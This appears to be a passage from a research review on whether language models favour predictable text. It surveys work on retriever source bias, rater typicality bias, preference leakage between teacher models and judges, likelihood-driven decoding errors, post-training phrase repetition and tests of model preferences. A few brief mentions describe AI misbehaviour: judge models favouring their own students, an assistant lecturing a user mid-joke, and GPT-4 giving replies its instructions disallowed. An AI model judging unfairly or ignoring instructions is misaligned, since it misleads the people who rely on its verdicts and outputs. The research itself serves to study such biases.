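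Perplexity itself explains little of the variation in scores. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, its correlation with the score ranged from −0.021 to −0.033 for the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, so it accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Either the style these retrievers favour has other features too, or perplexity matters mainly when two passages are otherwise almost equally relevant.

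To test their explanation, Huang and colleagues trained three groups of BERT retrievers that differed only in their examples of irrelevant passages. For the first group, these were passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so relevant and irrelevant examples had much the same style. This group's average preference was −0.023. The second group's examples also included irrelevant passages from the wider collection, and its preference was −0.097. The third group's examples came only from the wider collection, and its preference was −0.109.

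All three groups began with the same word-prediction training, but two of them showed more than four times as much bias as the third. But the retrievers with the least bias were also less accurate, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the irrelevant passages also changes how hard the task is. They call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

The temperature experiment's results are compatible with this explanation. Wang and colleagues may be right that fully trained retrievers respond to something correlated with low perplexity, but the retrievers could have learned to do so from relevance labels rather than from word prediction.

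### Raters who favour typical text

Judges could acquire a taste for familiar text in a similar way. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference typicality bias. They write the reward that people give to answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

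$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability a base model assigns to it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters reward typical wording even when it doesn't make an answer more useful.

To estimate $\alpha$, they compared the helpfulness scores within 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. They measured typicality as average log probability per token. The estimate was 0.57 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

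However, a clear, complete answer can be more helpful than a confusing one that is just as correct, and it may also be easier to predict. Part of $\alpha$ could therefore be a reward for good writing.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports how often five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in four collections of ratings, some from people and some from GPT-4. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, and with 2,500 pairs per collection, the lowest is within sampling error of 50%. A model trained to judge from such ratings could learn to treat likelihood as a sign of quality, much as a retriever can learn to treat style as a sign of relevance. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, because they were studying why post-training makes models write less varied text.

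The evidence is more direct for other features of style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers, and language models acting as judges. The researchers made answers longer, more heavily formatted, vaguer, fuller of jargon or more flattering, while trying to keep the rest the same. The models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. The researchers traced these biases to patterns in the preference data, and suggest that training magnified them.

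### Judges and their students

Developers also train models on answers written by other models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model that wrote the answers later judges the "student" trained on them. They fine-tuned copies of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Those three models then judged the students.

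Li and colleagues compared teachers in pairs. For each teacher's student, they averaged the win rates that the two teachers gave it, then calculated the percentage by which its own teacher's win rate exceeded that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's excess is 20%. The leakage score is the average of the two teachers' excesses.

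| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The judges had not written any of the text they judged and could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students. But a small classifier identified the right student among three with 82.4% accuracy, so each teacher had left traces in its student's writing. In a follow-up test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%.

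The training method also mattered. The score was 23.6% when Mistral imitated its teacher's answers, but 5.2% when it learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave a score of −2.7%.

All the Mistral students started from the same base model, so fine-tuning must have produced the differences that the judges responded to. Li and colleagues did not vary the judges' training, so the experiment does not show where the judges' preferences came from. But it suggests how a preference could spread, since a student model may later be used as a judge. If many developers train on text from the same few models, their models may come to share a preference for that style, as the models choosing between product descriptions seemed to.

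Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations, then had the two models judge their own answers against each other's. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. By comparison, Meta's own post-training had lowered Llama's score to 6.1, while Alibaba's had raised Qwen's to 7.6.

This fits the idea that shared post-training gives models similar preferences. But the scores could also have fallen because the two models' answers became more alike in quality, which makes poor judging look less like bias. The same problem affects another test, in which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two base models' answers in one lively style. The Llama-3.1-8B base model's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2, but the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers as well as hiding their style.

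### From retrievers to judges

The retrieval studies show that later training can lead a model to favour machine-written text, even if nobody intended to reward that style. They also show why a correlation between perplexity and a finished model's choices is weak evidence of which training stage produced the correlation. Both points also apply to models used as judges.

The size and direction of the effects in retrievers may not carry over to judges. A retriever's encoder is usually small, and fine-tuning trains it for a single new task that doesn't require predicting words. A judge is usually a much larger model that still produces its verdicts by next-token prediction, so likelihood could affect those verdicts in ways that don't occur in a retriever. The retrievers' mixed preferences before training on relevance labels also don't cleanly measure the effect of prediction training, because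 most of those models had already learned to match related texts.

Researchers could run an experiment like the one by Huang and colleagues on judges. They could train several copies of one base model to judge, using the same number of human-rated pairs for each. The preferred answer would be the likelier of the two in half the pairs for one copy and in 60% for another, with the pairs matched for difficulty. The bias would probably come from prediction training if the first copy still favoured low-perplexity answers of equal quality, and from the ratings if only the second copy did.

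## Do models steer towards predictable text when they write or choose?

Unlike a model judging existing text, a model that writes an answer or picks a task affects what text gets produced. A preference for predictable text could therefore show up in its actions.

### Improbable right answers

The best-known evidence that likelihood affects what models write comes from puzzles with one right answer. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on tasks such as decoding a simple cipher or reversing the order of a list of words. The procedure is the same whatever the words are, so a strange sentence should be no harder to recover than an ordinary one. The correct answers varied in likelihood, measured with GPT-2. The most likely were sentences from a news service, and the least likely were jumbles such as "Are their jungle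 of dogs a yet climbing own?"

| Task | GPT-4's accuracy, likely answer | GPT-4's accuracy, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The likelihood of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. On most other tasks, the input's likelihood made little difference.

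The models' mistakes often turned an unlikely answer into a likely one. In one test, the researchers changed a single word of an ordinary sentence before encoding it. When the correct answer was that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the original sentence more often than the correct one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines the evidence in the input with the model's prior expectations about the output:

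$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

If a model read the cipher perfectly, the first term on the right would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter. But suppose its reading is uncertain and favours "chanted" over "changed" by only 3 to 1, while "changed" is 20 times more likely in that sentence. The odds are then 20 to 3 in favour of "changed", a probability of 87%. If the model gets better at the cipher and its reading favours "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, it gives "chanted" a probability of 98%, even with the same expectations about the sentence.

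Predictability therefore affects the model's performance. A model that aimed only at accuracy would make the same mistakes if it were equally unsure of the letters, just as someone reading smudged handwriting guesses the usual word. A model that preferred predictable text as an outcome would have a reason to write "changed" even when it was sure the letter was a "t". The experiments don't test for this, because the model never has two acceptable answers to choose from.

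They also can't show which training stage is responsible, because all five models had gone through post-training. McCoy and colleagues focus on next-token prediction because it takes up most of training, but they expect any system that models the distribution of text to show similar effects.

The pull survived an early form of training for reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave four of the tasks to OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the likeliest. On all four tasks, it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. This looks more like difficulty than avoidance, since o1 worked longer to reach the improbable text. (The reasoning itself was hidden, so nobody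 could check how predictable it was.)

These results are from 2024, and the specific failures are probably out of date. Even then, McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on such tasks when it could run code. On the Bayesian account, likelihood should matter less as models get better at working out the answer reliably.

Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied the probability a model assigns to its own answer, given the question, in *When are likely answers right?*. They found that likelier answers were often more accurate when compared across different questions, but likelihood was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was right. Sampling methods that produced likelier answers also did not reliably raise accuracy. Reinforcement learning in post-training often compares several answers to one question, so if the likelier ones are no more often right,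 rewarding correct answers would do little to make a model favour likely wording.

### Fixed phrases after post-training

Post-training makes a model's own writing much more predictable. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) had base models and their post-trained versions each write 100 answers to 80 short prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that both used a similar variety of short phrases.

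The post-trained models often repeated the same long phrases across their answers to a prompt. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a model's answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a run of 25, about the length of a sentence. Base models repeated themselves too, but just over half as many of their answers shared a run of ten. In the examples that Li and colleagues mapped out, only the post-trained model's phrases formed an outline, appearing in the same order with varied text in between. The researchers call these phrases "anchor spans".

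When writing, the post-trained models gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. Yet they had become worse at predicting text by other writers, including the kind of conversations that assistants have. Further next-token training on such text did not close the gap. This is some evidence against the idea that anchor spans come from a stronger drive to predict, which should not make a model worse at prediction in general.

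Li and colleagues suggest that the phrases help a model plan. When a model writes by sampling, the next token is uncertain, and one bad token can spoil everything after it. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining an answer, only 5% of 300-token answers would survive, compared with 74% if the chance were 0.1%. Training that rewards good answers will therefore favour predictable writing, even if the grader doesn't reward predictability itself. The model would be using familiar phrases as a means to a good answer. This is a hypothesis, and Li and colleagues did not test whether removing the phrases makes answers worse.

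The comparison also doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because assistants such as Llama 2 Chat first go through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn from examples of good answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* followed OLMo-3 32B through each stage of training. The base version was no more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, it was more certain on its own text, but only when that text appeared as the assistant's reply. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to other formats, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards strengthened it. So in this model at least, supervised fine-tuning was enough to start the effect.

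In the same study, researchers gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B vague requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They collected 50 answers from each version for each of eight requests. For every request, the assistant chose its most common topic much more often than the base model did. When the researchers wrote the first few words of the answer, on a topic they had chosen, the assistant's later predictions became less certain, while the base model's became more certain, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what the text could be about.

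Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the same narrowing with the "branching factor", the effective number of next tokens a model has to choose from. If $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy per token of the text a model writes, the branching factor is

$$B = e^{\bar{H}}$$

Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Starting a base model's answer with a typical assistant's opening, such as "Sure", also lowered its branching factor quickly. Yang and colleagues infer that post-training mostly directs models onto predictable paths that the base model already contained.

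Yang and colleagues also found that text tends to become more predictable as a model goes on writing, in base models as well as assistants. Their sampling method, rather than steering that comes from prediction training, could explain much of this. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that a base model's entropy stayed roughly flat when the model sampled from its full probabilities, fell when sampling favoured likely tokens, and rose when it favoured unlikely ones. Yang and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens, up to a tenth of the probability at each step, which mildly favours likely text. A base model that keeps receiving likely tokens seems to expect more of the same. When Yang and colleagues inserted something unexpected, the branching factor rose again.

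### Drifting back to rhyme

Better evidence of steering would be a model that returned to predictable text after something had moved it away. A participant in a 2024 online discussion described behaviour like this. When asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme, an assistant would start as instructed, then gradually slip back into regular rhyme. When someone partly succeeded in getting it to tell an offensive joke, it would begin as if to tell it, then lecture the user.

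By contrast, an early GPT-3 model, which the participant described as a base model, would typically finish the unrhymed poem and then continue with a blog post or some comments, since these often follow a poem on a web page. The participant attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards an assistant for how the whole answer turns out. The participant said newer base models also drift a little because their training text now includes many conversations with assistants.

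These are one person's observations, without counts. If they are right, they suggest that models steer towards whatever graders rewarded, which may or may not be predictable text. A lecture in place of a joke is easier to explain by what graders liked than by predictability. Rhyme is harder to interpret because graders may like it, but it also limits which words can end the next line.

Drift can also happen without steering. Suppose an unrhymed verse has a 10% chance of being followed by a rhymed one, while a rhymed verse has only a 1% chance of being followed by an unrhymed one, because the model continues whatever pattern is already in the text. A poem that starts unrhymed then has a 63% chance of rhyming ten verses later, and a 91% chance in the long run. A model that was steering would do more. For example, it might set up rhymes in advance, or return to rhyme faster when told that the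 poem would be long.

### The random-letters test

The discussion had begun with a small experiment that tried to test directly whether a language model might value predicting tokens, much as people value some of the rewards that shaped them. The experiment used two prompts. In the first, the user is thinking of either 1 or 0 and asks the model to guess which. The model should reply "1" if it guesses 1 and the word "zero" if it guesses 0. The second prompt is the same, except that a model that guesses 0 should reply with a string of random letters.

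Random letters are among the least predictable kinds of text. If each letter is one token and all 26 are equally likely, each has a log loss of 3.26, so ten letters have a total log loss of about 33. The reply "1" adds almost no log loss after its first token. A preference for predictable text would therefore strongly favor guessing 1 under the second prompt.

GPT-4 gave both replies about equally often under the first prompt. Under the second, it never wrote the letters. It nearly always replied "1" and occasionally "0", which the instructions did not allow. The tester tried several variations, with ten replies to each, and got the same pattern. Google's Gemini Advanced gave similar results, though with some bias under the first prompt. Claude 3 gave both replies to the first prompt, but under the second it wrote a different string of random letters every time.

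GPT-4's results could come from the way the software samples tokens. The temperature setting, $T$, changes the model's probabilities before a token is drawn:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Suppose GPT-4 is evenly split between its two guesses, "1" and a random string. The token "1" has a probability of 0.5, but a random string could start in many ways, so the other 0.5 is spread over 50 first tokens with 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares every probability, which gives 0.25 for "1" and 0.0001 for each of the others, or 0.005 in total. The probability of "1" is then 0.25/0.255, or about 98%.

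| Temperature | Chance of "1" in one reply | Chance of "1" in all ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 82% |

The same thing doesn't happen under the first prompt, because if "1" and "zero" are single tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, they stay equally likely at every temperature. A model with no preference could therefore behave as GPT-4 did under both prompts. But this explanation works only if the temperature was well below 1, since GPT-4 avoided the letters in several sets of ten. The tester assumed that ChatGPT's temperature was close to 1 but didn't know the actual value.

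Sampling can't explain Claude 3's behaviour as easily, because to write letters every time, Claude 3 must have favoured them from the start. It may have treated the unusual request for random letters as the point of the prompt. Whatever the reason, a preference for predictable text would have produced the opposite choice.

One reply in the discussion suggested that the difference came from post-training. GPT-4 had learned from human ratings and Claude 3 probably from ratings by another AI, so the next step was to test more models whose training was known. Another reply pointed out that Claude 3 might split text into different tokens, which could affect the size of a sampling bias. If random strings began with one of five tokens instead of 50, with a probability of 0.1 each, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the chance of "1" to only 83%. The bias would still favour "1", so different tokens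 alone would not make Claude 3 choose letters every time.

Most of the other replies debated whether training shapes a network only to predict the next token or also to prepare for later ones, which Wu and colleagues studied. Neither position implies that a model would avoid random letters, because the training text is fixed, so the model isn't rewarded for making later text easier to predict.

### What a sound test needs

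The random-letters test is a good idea because it gives a model a choice between two actions, one leading to more predictable text than the other. But the choice is evidence of a preference only if it has no simpler explanation.

The two options should be equally good answers and fit the instructions equally well. For example, an experimenter could ask a model either to copy 40 random digits from the prompt or to make up 40 new ones. The two lists would look alike, but the model can predict copied digits almost perfectly, while truly random ones have a log loss of 2.30 each, or 92 for the whole list. The options would still differ in other ways. The model may be more confident that it can copy correctly, for instance, or copying may be duller. The experimenter would therefore need many different pairs, including some in which the predictable option is harder or more interesting.

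The model should give its choice as a single token, such as "A" or "B", before doing the task. Temperature can then exaggerate a preference between the options but cannot create one from an even split. Better still, the experimenter can read the two probabilities directly instead of sampling. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a study of how models choose between investments, does this with the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers.

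A preference should also be worth something to the model. Suppose option A leads to text with a total log loss that is lower by $\Delta S$, but requires $\Delta C$ more work. After averaging over both orders of the options, the choice might follow

$$\log\frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{B})} = \lambda\,\Delta S - \kappa\,\Delta C$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the model favours predictable text, and $\kappa$ how strongly it avoids extra work. If $\lambda$ is zero, any extra work should shift the model towards B. If the model is still evenly split between copying 60 digits and inventing 40, the predictability of the copied text offsets the work of writing 20 more digits. Repeating the test with different amounts of work would show whether this trade-off is stable.

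Even then, the model might be choosing the text that is easier to write. An experiment could test for a preference about the world by using text the model doesn't have to write. For example, the model could choose whether a program displays a file of predictable text or a file of unpredictable text, and do some extra work to get the file it chose. If the experimenter then swapped the files, a model with a preference about which text is displayed should change its choice once it learned of the swap.

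Finally, the test should include the base model and each stage of post-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they would need examples of earlier choices in the prompt, split evenly between the two options. Their answers would also need careful interpretation, because a base model may only be predicting what the writer of such a text would choose.

Models seem to have some of the abilities they would need to act on a preference for predictable output. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* had open models choose between two options, neither of them correct, and told them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several shifted their probabilities in the requested direction. The researchers could also raise or lower entropy without the instruction by adjusting a pattern of internal activity. This shows that models can change how predictable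 their output is when asked, but not that they do so out of preference.

### Choices between tasks and outcomes

Several recent studies look for preferences in general, and some meet part of this standard. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between descriptions of possible outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a single utility function, which scores every outcome so that higher-scoring ones are chosen more often. The fit improved as models became more capable. The outcomes were events in the world, ranging from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. But the models' choices had no consequences, and the study was not designed to separate outcomes by how predictable the resulting text would be.

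By contrast, Wang and colleagues had each model carry out the tasks it picked. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of each task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, and others creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. At the same output length, models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

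A preference for predictable text would produce roughly the opposite result. Each temperature has only one correct conversion, so a capable model should be able to predict the output easily, while a metaphor can be written in many ways. A preference for low total log loss would therefore make a model more inclined to cut short the metaphors than the conversions. The study did not measure log loss, and models sometimes get conversions wrong, but it is hard to see how a strong preference for predictable text could lead to this result.

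Another of their experiments seems at first to support such a preference. The researchers let models write whatever they liked, then had a language model turn 20 of the results into questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of real questions from Quora. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means a model would choose the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time.

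A model's free writing probably has low perplexity under that model, so answers to the leisure questions may have been unusually predictable. The free writing was also very uniform, with a contemplative tone in 336 of 400 essays and memory and attention as the most common subjects. But the models may have preferred those subjects for other reasons, or preferred the wording of the questions. A language model had written the leisure questions and people had written the others, and Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions. Having the same model rewrite all the questions and measuring the perplexity of the answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

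Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and corrected for position bias, which was large in several models. They say that training objectives do not easily explain many of the preferences they found, including those for leisure and against tedium. They had no base models for comparison, so they could not test which preferences came from prediction training and which from post-training.

*Social Priors* (2026) used the same kind of choice with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, but read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly and presented every pair in both orders, which removes the sampling problem that affected the random-letters test. It also let models decline both tasks and varied who would benefit from the work. Its measure of tedium still doesn't separate dull work from predictable text, since repetitive tasks usually involve both.

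There is less evidence that models will accept a burden to get what they prefer. In the tedium experiment, that burden was the work itself. According to Wang and colleagues, another team offered models things they preferred as a reward for better performance and found no reliable effect. A model may therefore choose one task over another quite consistently without working harder to get it.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used the activations of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to train a linear formula that predicts which tasks they choose. Adjusting the activations in the direction the formula identified had a large effect on which task a model completed, so the formula had picked up something that influences choice. Harmful tasks normally scored lower than harmless ones along this direction, but this reversed when the model played an evil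 character.

The same method could help find the source of any preference for predictable text. If the preference came from prediction training, it should appear in the base model and persist whichever character the model plays. If it appeared only when the model was acting as an assistant, post-training would be the more likely source.
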